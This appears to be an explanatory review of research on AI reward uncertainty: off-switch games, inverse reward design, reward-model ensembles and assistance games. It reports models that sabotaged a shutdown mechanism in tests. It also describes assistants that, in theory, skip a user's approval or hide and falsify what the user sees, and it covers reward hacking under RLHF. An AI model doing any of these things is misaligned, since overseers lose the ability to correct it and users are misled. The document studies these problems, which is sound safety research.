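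Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. Their robot picks whichever preferences best fit the orders, ignoring any earlier expectations about the human. Some set of preferences will usually make any single order the best one, so the robot should agree with almost any order taken on its own. If it often doesn't, its model is probably missing something. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders while it runs this check, and keeps obeying if the check suggests that features are missing. This improved results when features were missing and did no harm when none were. Unlike with full Bayesian reasoning, misjudging how error-prone the human is doesn't change what the robot does. The researchers recommend erring on the side of obedience until models of people are much better.

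Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a check of this kind catches only the errors its designers thought of. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game. He describes an AI that can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which. In one case in ten, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the AI calculates the value of the bad outcome as 54 instead of −50.

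The faulty AI takes the risky action even when the human orders it to shut down, because that action looks better under every preference it considers possible. The −50 payoff comes up in 5% of games and lowers the average by 2.5. The human can never win more than 2, so even a human who plays perfectly loses on average.

For comparison, Carey considers an AI whose programmers have hard-coded it to obey shutdown orders. The human tells it to take the safe action, then tells it to shut down if it doesn't. This earns 1 when the AI works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But hard-coding fails if the AI can avoid the situations in which the shutdown order works. Rewarding the AI for shutting down doesn't solve this safely, because a large enough reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly.

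Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on one small piece of code that engineers can verify, rather than on an entire set of beliefs being right. This is the most serious objection for anyone designing a real system, because Theorem 1 assumes that the robot's beliefs follow correctly from the evidence, and an off switch is there partly in case they don't.

### When the AI knows something the human doesn't

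In the original game, the human knows everything that matters about the action. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI helping a human sometimes does best by not checking with the human, even if the human is perfectly rational.

In one example, an AI has code to delete files from a user's computer. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

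| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, a user with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5 and sensibly refuses, while a user with version 2.0 accepts. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The AI can do better by running the older code without asking and asking only when it has the newer code. The user then knows that the AI has the newer code whenever it asks, and the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

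Giving the human more information can reduce the AI's deference instead of restoring it. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always waits if the user can see only the first digit. If the user can see the full version number, the AI no longer waits when it has one of the two kinds of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. The extra information allows a better joint plan, which happens to involve less checking. Letting the AI send a few more messages can have the same effect.

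A complete report from the AI solves the problem. If the AI can tell the user everything it knows, at least one of the best plans has it defer every time. In the file example, the AI would say which version the code was for, the user would approve only matching code, and the average would be 2, which is higher than under any plan without the report.

In these games, skipping the check is by definition good for the human, as measured by the payoffs. Garber and colleagues point out that payoffs may not include everything people care about, in which case an AI that acts alone to maximise them could do harm. Their model also has only one round and assumes feedback is free. The examples show that the incentive can exist, but not how often it would arise in practice.

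### When the AI controls what the human sees

A veto protects the user only if the user can see what is happening, and often the assistant decides what the user sees. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) find three reasons why an assistant might withhold information even if it fully shares its user's goals.

The assistant may know something it can't say directly. Suppose a user asks for the available versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which will work on the user's machine. If the assistant can't send a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list.

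The assistant may want to learn the user's preferences. Suppose a user cares a lot about whether a computer has a fast graphics chip and only a little about who made its processor. If neither of the two available machines has such a chip, the assistant could falsely show one as having it to see which the user picks. The user's choice would help the assistant choose for them later.

The user may also make fewer mistakes with less to read. In the paper's example, one of two command options is useless and the other is worth either 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact value, while a short summary only identifies the better option. The user errs more often when the options seem close in value. With the paper's assumed error rate, the user's average payoff is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The difference is tiny, but an assistant maximising the user's payoff would hide the manual.

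Better communication removes the first two incentives. If the assistant can tell the user everything it knows, it has no need to edit the list, and if the user can also describe their preferences, it has no need to present a false choice. The incentive to simplify remains. Many people would welcome a good summary, but the same incentive could lead an assistant to leave out a risk that would have made the user say no.

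Emmons and colleagues also give an example in which an assistance game does better than ordinary training. An assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no logs, and the installation works half the time. Running an experiment is worth 1 to the user if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. The best assistant turns logging on so that the user can see any failure, which raises the user's average payoff from 0 to 0.5. They cite earlier research that found RLHF can reward a model for hiding error messages, because people rate work higher when it appears to have gone well.

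### Preferences that don't form a ranking

All these models assume that the human can rank any two outcomes. But someone choosing between a cheap flight and a direct one may find that neither is better, and pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if people must choose anyway, an AI that assumes a complete ranking will mistake a rational person for an error-prone one. If that AI also has no uncertainty, it will never defer to that person.

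Their remedy is to let people answer that they can't compare the options, and to have the AI learn several reward functions for each person instead of one. If the human is rational, deferring is then never worse than acting alone. This matters for RLHF because the people who compare responses usually have to pick one. However, the AI then has more to learn, so the researchers expect it to defer more often.

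For shutdown itself, they propose a strict priority that doesn't depend on uncertainty. Suppose an AI earns 100 points for obeying a shutdown order and 10 for each task it finishes. With eleven tasks left, it scores more by ignoring the order. A larger reward for obeying only increases the number of tasks needed to outweigh it. Under a strict priority, the AI compares its options on obedience first and considers the tasks only to break ties, so no number of tasks can outweigh the order. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also builds corrigibility from a small set of separate reward functions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that this approach ranks the functions in order of priority and needs no uncertainty about preferences.

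Strict priorities work badly for vague or risky matters. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so an AI that gave absolute priority to "do not kill" could never drive. An order to shut down is much clearer, although people may not want it obeyed in every situation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore requires the AI to obey only in specified circumstances. It also drops an older demand that the AI never try to bring about its own shutdown, since an AI about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should.

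If corrigibility can come from a priority built into the system, uncertainty is only one way to get it. A system could also follow a strict rule for shutdown, where the instruction is clear and mistakes are serious, and rely on uncertainty for everyday decisions about when to check with the user.

### What carries over to language models

Chatbots and the agents built on them don't calculate Δ before they act. Theorem 1 describes an ideal decision-maker, so we can't use it to predict whether a trained language model will accept correction.

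Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 people, who each made 30 error-prone choices, and compared four ways for an AI to learn from them. The version that kept only a single best estimate of each person's reward function never deferred. The three that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, and even a rough approximation worked nearly as well as a precise one. This casts doubt on one part of ordinary training, because a standard reward model also produces a single score and so can't supply the uncertainty that makes deference worthwhile. A language model could still learn to defer in some other way.

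Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which a model worked through a series of tasks and learned that it would be shut down when it asked for the next one. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the job. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) than in the user's message. Benavoli and colleagues interpret this as a system maximising its reward, but a habit of finishing tasks, picked up in training, would produce the same behaviour. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

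Training might also produce corrigibility directly. *The Veto Variable* describes AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility a stable trait. This approach would suit language models better than the off-switch game does, because it doesn't require explicit beliefs about reward functions. Its weakness is that developers can reward only the deference they see.

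The calculation is most useful to developers who build software around a language model. A coding agent that asks for permission before running a command is making the third move in the off-switch game. Its developers can estimate how often the command would do harm, how often users catch a bad one, and how much value is lost to each interruption. Suppose a command is worth +10 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. Running it without asking is worth 7 on average. If users approve every good command and catch half the bad ones, asking is worth 8 minus the loss from the interruption. If they approve everything, asking is worth 7 minus that loss, so the prompt only wastes their time. A clear statement of what the command will do could therefore be worth more than a second request for permission.

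## Is an uncertain AI safer in situations nobody planned for?

Correction only helps if a person sees the problem in time, and an AI may be unsupervised when it meets something its designers never considered. Meeting something new in this way is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those it meets in use. An AI that is uncertain about its reward function can be safer in these situations because it can allow for not having been told how to value the new thing. For this to work, its uncertainty has to rise when the situation is unfamiliar, and it has to plan cautiously. Both can work in simple simulations, but language models' uncertainty estimates often fail in unfamiliar situations, where developers need them.

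### The stated reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot called Rob to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She writes a reward function that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. Rob then comes across lava, which Alice never considered. Her function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes the function literally drives into it.

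Inverse reward design treats the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. Rob assumes only that it leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind when she wrote it. In symbols:

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

Here w̃ is the list of weights Alice wrote down, w is the list that expresses what she really wants, and M̃ is the training map she had in mind. A robot that followed w̃ on that map would cross a certain number of squares of each terrain, and φ̃ holds those numbers. The product w · φ̃ is therefore how good that behaviour would really be for Alice. The number β describes her skill: the higher it is, the more reliably she writes a function that produces good behaviour. Bayes' rule then gives Rob's belief about what she wants:

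P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is Rob's belief before he sees Alice's function. Z(w) sums the exponential term over every function she could have written, so a candidate doesn't look likely just because it rates every behaviour highly.

Suppose the training map offers two routes. One crosses six squares of dirt, and the other crosses two of dirt and two of grass. Each square subtracts 1 point, and each grass square subtracts 2 more if Alice dislikes grass. Rob thinks she is equally likely to dislike grass or not mind it. The dirt route is worth −6 either way, while the grass route is worth −8 if she dislikes grass and −4 if she doesn't mind it. Alice can write "avoid grass" or "ignore grass", and she writes "avoid grass". With β = 1, she would write this with probability 88% if she dislikes grass and 12% if she doesn't mind it, so Rob becomes 88% sure that she dislikes it.

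Rob learns nothing about lava from Alice's function, because the training map has none. The function leads to the same routes on that map, and those routes are equally valuable to her, whether she hates lava, loves it or doesn't care. Even if she had written a zero next to "lava", Rob should treat that zero as uninformative.

To compute Z(w) exactly, Rob would have to plan a route for every function Alice might have written. In one of the researchers' shortcuts, he works out how he would behave on the training map under the function she did write, then treats that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it. The more skilled he assumes she is, the more of these demonstrations he counts.

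### Planning for the worst case

Knowing that lava might be bad doesn't yet keep Rob out of it. As an earlier section showed, a robot that maximises average reward and can't learn more ignores the spread of its belief. Suppose that a lava square might be worth −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability, and that Rob can drive straight across one such square in four steps or go around it in eight:

| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
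|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, across lava | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

The straight route has the better average, and the detour has the better worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a form of risk-averse planning:

route = argmax min w · φ(route)

Rob samples weight lists from his belief, scores each route under the list least favourable to it, and takes the route with the highest score. In a stricter version, he picks the least favourable list separately for every step. The stricter version was much more robust in a preliminary comparison, probably because a limited sample may well contain one list with a bad value for lava and another with a bad value for grass, but no list with bad values for both.

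### Lavaland

The researchers tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of squares. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared a robot using inverse reward design with one that took the stated reward literally, measuring the share of runs in which each entered lava.

In the easier conditions, the robot had a ready-made indicator for each type of terrain. One of these conditions tested for reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward function instead of doing what the designer wanted. Two sensors always agreed during training, but in the test one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The literal robot could mistake lava for the target. Rob couldn't tell from the training map which sensor Alice's reward was meant to depend on, so he went to a target that both sensors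 recognised.

In the harder conditions, the robot saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers, with a different typical pattern for each terrain. Nobody gave it an indicator for lava. The simulated designer valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, and turned those values into a reward function in one of two ways:

- **Raw observations.** A linear formula, fitted to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains, predicted the reward of a square directly from its 50 numbers.
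- **Classifier features.** A classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label.

With raw observations, the results were much like those in the easier conditions. The robot using inverse reward design largely avoided lava, even though it had no concept of lava, because reward functions that would penalise the numbers it observed on lava squares fitted Alice's behaviour as well as the one she wrote. With classifier features, both robots did worse. The classifier had no label for lava, so on most maps it had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava square as a target. The inference was also harder, because the robot had to find a reward function that explained the training behaviour, and work out how unsure to be about it, from labels that left out most of the information.

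Lavaland shows that the mechanism works in a small world with a simulated designer. This is weaker evidence that it would work with human designers, whose mistakes may follow patterns that the formula for Alice doesn't include.

### Where is zero?

Worst-case planning has a technical problem that average-case planning avoids. Rewards are relative, so adding 100 points to every outcome under one reward function changes nothing about what that function recommends. But it can change the worst case. Suppose there are two actions and two possible reward functions:

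| | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 | Worst case | Worst case after adding 100 to function 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Action B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The rule chooses B before the change and A afterwards, though each function still ranks the two actions as it did before. The planner needs a common reference point, and whatever it uses becomes the default. If B counts as zero under both functions, A scores +4 and −1, so the planner chooses B. If A counts as zero, B scores −4 and +1, so it chooses A. The planner chooses an alternative over the default only if the alternative is better under every reward function it considers.

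Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. One was the robot's starting position, which makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. This suits a robot on a lawn better than a car on a motorway. Comparing each route with typical behaviour on the training map worked best in Lavaland. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant that a familiar kind of route was usually still available. In an environment that had changed more, there might be no such route.

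### Unfamiliar good things

An AI that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, a problem Liampas (2023) calls "blindness to success" in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*. A robot that planned this way would drive around a pot of gold as carefully as it drives around lava. A flight assistant would never book a new airline, however good, if one of its possible reward functions rated new airlines badly.

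Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that questioning people would be the remedy, and Liampas built a system that does this. It groups the environments it encounters into batches, and for each batch it selects a set of possible reward functions and has a person choose which works best in each environment. In the meantime it plans cautiously, either for the worst case or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average reward. In experiments on 12-by-12 grids, it adapted quickly when new features appeared in later batches. So caution can be temporary if someone is available to answer and can judge what a reward function will do in an unfamiliar environment.

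### Reward models that disagree

Training an assistant with RLHF also causes distribution shift. As the assistant learns to write whatever scores highly, its responses drift away from those the reward model was trained on. If the reward model overrates some unusual kind of response, the assistant will tend to learn to produce it.

A common defence is an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same responses. If the models make different mistakes, their disagreement is a warning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k:

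mean = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k

worst case = the lowest of R₁ to R_k

penalised mean = mean − λ × variance

Here is how they treat three invented responses, with λ = 0.5:

| Response | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Worst case | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fools four models | 8, 8, 8, 8, −2 | 6 | −2 | −2 |
| Fools all five | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

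The two cautious rules reject the response that fools four models, and the mean doesn't. All three prefer the response that fools everyone.

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on data it had labelled. The models in each ensemble differed only in their random starting points. In one condition, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then had a language model write up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and picked the one the ensemble scored highest.

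As scored by the large model, ensembles improved the final answers by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% with noisy labels. With noisy labels, picking by the mean eventually made answers worse as the search went on, but the two cautious rules never did. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced this problem but removed it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which made the answers noticeably worse.

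Hahami and colleagues have since shown that the three rules are versions of one formula:

effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here β is the weight of the drift penalty, and E averages over the possible rewards r. When β is very large, the formula gives the mean, and when β is close to zero, it gives the worst case. In between, it gives roughly the mean minus variance/(2β). The response that fools four models gets about 5.0 at β = 10 and −0.4 at β = 1. The response that fools all five gets 8 at every β, so no choice of rule catches it.

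### Mistakes that the whole ensemble shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) at Google investigated how often all the reward models make the same mistake. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, five from each of five language models that had been trained from scratch. On familiar data the 25 were almost equally accurate. But when two reward models built on different language models each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. So the reward models had learned different things, and the differences showed only outside the original data.

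That variety helped in a summarisation task. The researchers used each kind of reward model to choose among candidate summaries, then used a larger reward model to judge whether the choice beat the original model's summary. It did so 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble built on one language model, and 90% with an ensemble built on five different language models. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked about as well as any more cautious way of combining them.

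The reference-point problem occurred here too. Comparisons between two responses reveal only the difference in their rewards, so each reward model's scores for a given prompt could be shifted by a different constant. Taking the minimum score across models would then be meaningless, so Eisenstein and colleagues had to train the models to keep their scores centred on zero.

Even the most varied ensembles didn't stop reward hacking, because all the reward models in each ensemble gave high scores to the same faults. In one dataset, about 8% of the responses people preferred were lists, as were about 8% of those they rejected. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the assistant was trained for quality. When it was trained for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the risk of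 getting one wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation matters for any method that relies on disagreement between models. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well for close calls between familiar kinds of response. But far from the training data, the models may all extend the same pattern in the same direction, and so agree about responses unlike any in that data. For example, if slightly longer summaries were slightly better in the data, five models can all give an extremely long one a high score.

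Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the scores alone can never reveal an error shared by every model in the ensemble. If every model scores lists 3 points too high, the scores are the same as they would be if lists really were 3 points better. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings or a check of the answer.

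They also work out how much an extra model is worth when errors overlap. If J models have errors of equal size and an average correlation of ρ, the ensemble is only as good as this many independent models:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In one of their tests, four models counted as about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors. With that much correlation, even an unlimited number of models would count as only 1.8. These estimates may be too pessimistic, because the researchers used another AI model as the standard of truth, and that model's errors look like errors shared by the whole ensemble.

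A second test used school maths problems, so answers could be checked for correctness. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and panels of up to five judges picked one. The full panel, averaging its judges' scores, picked a correct answer for 10% of the test problems, although at least one of the 32 was correct for about 37%. The panel beat a single judge by about 3 percentage points on average and was much less prone to overrating its choice. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly picked better answers than the mean. The test used a single task and a weak model, but its results agree with the earlier ones from Google.

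More searching makes a shared error more costly. Afrin and Shihab show that if extreme errors are about as rare as on a bell curve, the average amount by which the winner is overrated, apart from any constant offset, is at most

s √(2 ln K)

where s is the typical error in the ensemble's average score and K is the number of candidates. With 32 candidates the limit is 2.6 times s, and with 12,500 it is 4.3 times s. It grows slowly, but it never stops growing.

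Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve maths problems by maximising the average approval of four evaluators: itself and models from three other developers. Its accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the evaluators' approval kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this mathematically. As an ensemble grows, training against it gets closer to producing the behaviour that maximises the models' average reward, which is the wrong target if the models share a bias.

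### Better uncertainty estimates

Researchers have several other ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, and none is clearly best. *RewardUQ* compares four common methods, including two kinds of ensemble, across three datasets and a range of model sizes, and finds that the best method depends on the dataset and the model. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that leave most of the starting model unchanged did much better if it had already been trained as a reward model. The benefit of larger models tailed off, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The study measured how well each method judged a fixed set of comparisons, but didn't test what happens when an assistant trains against it.

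Pan and colleagues did train assistants, using a method that gives less weight to uncertain rewards. It estimates the uncertainty with conformal prediction, which sets the width of each error bar from the errors a model made on a separate set of examples. On three datasets, the method produced more accurate error bars, less reward hacking and better responses than standard training. However, conformal prediction's usual guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the examples used to set the error bars, and an assistant's responses become less like those examples as it trains.

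Caution at one stage of training can make a later stage less safe. Developers often first train a model on a fixed dataset and penalise it for straying from its original behaviour, assuming that this conservative start makes later training safer. But *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative initial training led reasoning models to do more reward hacking later, when they produced responses unlike those in the dataset.

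Accounting for reward uncertainty makes this kind of training somewhat more robust. The evidence for gains is fairly consistent when models make different mistakes, but there is little evidence that any of these uncertainty estimates reliably detects a new kind of mistake that all the models make.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

An AI can also ask for help whenever a situation looks unfamiliar, without estimating how good or bad the situation is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this approach in settings where mistakes can't be undone. Most learning theory assumes a system can try everything and make up for its errors later, but a surgical robot can't.

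In this model, an agent faces a long series of situations. In each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, so small risks compound. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout.

Their first result is that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent find it in another. An agent that seldom asks has no guidance in most regions and has to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but the agent makes so many that the risks add up to near-certain catastrophe.

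The positive result needs several assumptions:

- The mentor is always available. The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so a careless mentor produces a careless agent.
- What is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot should usually call for the same response.
- The agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are.
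- The mentor's way of choosing belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless.

The agent learns to predict what the mentor would do. Before taking the action it predicts, it looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose that action, and if it finds none, it asks the mentor. Over a long enough period, both the total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps spent asking approach zero.

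Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that also have to achieve something, in a world where their actions affect what happens next. Without help, such an agent can face two untried actions, one leading to lasting success and the other to lasting failure, with no way to tell them apart. With a mentor and similar assumptions, its average performance approaches the mentor's. Over T steps, the number of questions grows no faster than

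T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. The share of steps with a question does fall towards zero, but extremely slowly if n is large. Leaving out constant factors, the limit works out like this:

| Features | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | Increase in T needed to halve that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 10 | 53% | About 4 million times |
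| 50 | 87% | About 5 × 10³⁰ times |

With 50 features, as in the harder version of Lavaland, the guarantee allows the agent to ask almost all the time. These are upper limits, and a real agent might need far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with past examples could reduce the number a lot. They also say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

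A system can also learn which situations to avoid or get help with. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to recognise states they couldn't get out of alone, such as having pushed an object off a table. The robots learned to avoid those states and to call for help if they entered one. They needed less human intervention than robots using earlier methods. This works only if a person can undo what the robot can't, for example by putting the object back on the table.

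### When the true reward function is missing

Another weakness of inverse reward design is that it can't find a reward function that isn't among its candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a version of Lavaland in which the robot sees each terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue. A weighted sum of those three numbers probably can't express what Alice wants.

Simple arithmetic shows how badly this could go. On a screen, yellow is red plus green. Suppose target squares are pure yellow, grass is pure green and lava is pure red. Any weighted sum of the colours then has to satisfy

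value of lava = value of target − value of grass

With Alice's values of 1 for the target and −0.2 for grass, lava is worth 1.2, more than the target. Every candidate that ranks the target above grass gives lava a positive value, so planning for the worst case among them doesn't help. More evidence that Alice likes targets and dislikes grass would only make the robot more confident that lava is good.

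An assistant that books travel could likewise be very unsure how its user weighs price against comfort and still choose a route through a country where the user would be arrested, because none of the reward functions it considers possible accounts for that danger.

Plaut and colleagues raise this as a general difficulty for Bayesian methods, which need to start with the truth, or something close to it, among the possibilities they consider. A robot can avoid this difficulty by measuring how unfamiliar a situation is. In the colour example, pure red is some distance from yellow, green and brown, so a robot with a strict enough threshold would stop and ask about lava even though lava is acceptable under every plausible reward function.

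But a distance check can only use the information it receives. In the Lavaland condition with a classifier, once a lava square is labelled "target", the rest of the system cannot distinguish it from a real target. Its distance from the nearest familiar square is zero, so the check does not prompt the robot to ask. A developer who wants a system to detect new things therefore has to run the check on the original observations, before any other component has sorted them into familiar categories.

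## Does uncertainty help an assistant adapt to its user?

Unlike the robot in Lavaland, which had to cope with unfamiliar terrain, an everyday assistant mostly has to cope with unfamiliar users. An assistant that tracks several possibilities for what a user wants should adapt better to that user with each action it observes. In the largest test so far, in the game Minecraft, such an assistant helped people far more than one trained to imitate a human helper, though its uncertainty may not be the only reason. Language models can also track a user's goals in conversation, but they struggle with preferences that the user forms only during the task.

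### The assistance game, formally

An assistance game has six parts:

- a set of states, S, which describe the world
- a set of actions for the human and another for the assistant
- a set of possible reward parameters, Θ, such as all the houses the human might want to build
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state
- a reward function, R, that depends on the state, both actions and the true parameters θ
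- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

At the start, chance selects a state and a θ, and only the human sees θ. Both players then act at every step, and both try to maximise the same quantity:

J = E[Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ)]

Here a_t^H and a_t^R are the actions of the human and the assistant (the "robot") at step t. The human chooses actions based on the state and θ, while the assistant chooses based on the state and the history of both their actions, which is its only evidence about θ. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a version for conversations in which the actions are messages, θ is the user's intention, and either side can end the exchange.

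Finding the best strategy is very hard because the assistant needs a plan for every belief it might come to hold. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient methods with a guarantee for a human and an assistant who play together repeatedly. Over T rounds, the pair earns at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best joint plan would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows no faster than about T^(3/4). The shortfall per round therefore shrinks, but halving it can take 16 times as many rounds. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a share above 63%. This limit applies to the worst case, and a game with more structure may be much easier.

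### Helping to build an unknown house

House-building has that kind of structure, because walls tend to be straight and roofs symmetrical. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an assistant helped a person build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, where players place and break blocks. Only the person could see the design. Each position in the 11 by 10 by 10 grid could be empty or hold one of nine kinds of block, and there were more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work on assistance games. A correct placement or removal earned 1 point, and an incorrect one lost 1 point.

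The researchers first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard form of reinforcement learning. The assistant could learn to build a house when it knew the design, but contributed nothing when it didn't. This was partly because both players share the reward, so the assistant's score also depended on what the human did. Even a sensible guess also lost a point if it was wrong. Most placements were wrong early in training, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing. Heavy tuning raised its contribution to 7% of the house, partly by rewarding it only for its own blocks. This reward differs from the one in the assistance game, and the researchers warn that it could encourage an assistant to stop the human from acting so that it can place the blocks itself.

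The researchers' own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and the conditions for winning, but an assistant isn't given the goal or told how the human will respond. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict four things from the interaction so far: which block belongs in each position, what the human will do next, how much reward is still to come, and which action the search will favour.

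The search tries an action, samples a human response from the network's prediction, and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses. If the network gives a 70% chance that a position should hold stone and a 30% chance that it should be empty, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. As explained earlier, a system that only averages like this behaves as if it were certain. But AssistanceZero recalculates the probabilities after each imagined human action, so its plans allow for what it will learn. During training, it practises with a simulated human on randomly chosen houses and adjusts its predictions to match what happened.

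The researchers tested the trained assistants on new houses, first with a simulated human and then with 16 real people. Each participant built the same house five times. After a practice build, they built it alone, with each of two AI assistants, and with an experienced Minecraft player, in random order.

| Assistant | Share of house it built (simulation) | Human's building actions (simulation) | Helpfulness out of 5 (real people) |
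|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 | – |
| Predicts the human's next action | 2% | 240 | Not tested |
| Imitates a human helper | 3% | 241 | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 26% | 179 | 3.1 |
| Human expert | Not tested | Not tested | 4.0 |

AssistanceZero saved the simulated human about 65 actions. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions with it than they did alone.

### Learning from corrections

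Participants were especially impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and the human broke a single block. The assistant then removed the rest of that row, although nobody had programmed it to do so. If the network assigns some probability to walls four blocks high and some to walls five blocks high, a broken block in the fifth row is strong evidence for four, and that changes its prediction for the entire row.

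The quality of such inferences depends on the assistant's assumptions about people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans as practice partners for assistants. Two of them pursued the most reward and finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people. Assistants that had practised with these two did worst when paired with other simulated humans. The best practice partners combined some planning with imitation of five real people, recorded over 18 sessions, and built at close to human speed.

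A person may also act to be understood, and an assistant that expects this can learn faster. Consider the robot described earlier, which watches someone build either a tower or a wall, where the best next move for the tower would also suit the wall. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows that if the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure that the person wants the wall, someone who wants the tower has no sensible move that would correct the robot's belief in time. The proposed remedy is for the robot to assume that the person anticipates how it will interpret each move. Someone who wanted the wall could have made the move that suits only the wall, so the shared move now indicates the tower. In a special class of games, one move is enough to reveal the goal. Other researchers have objected that such a robot may misread people who aren't trying to signal anything.

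### How much of the gain comes from uncertainty?

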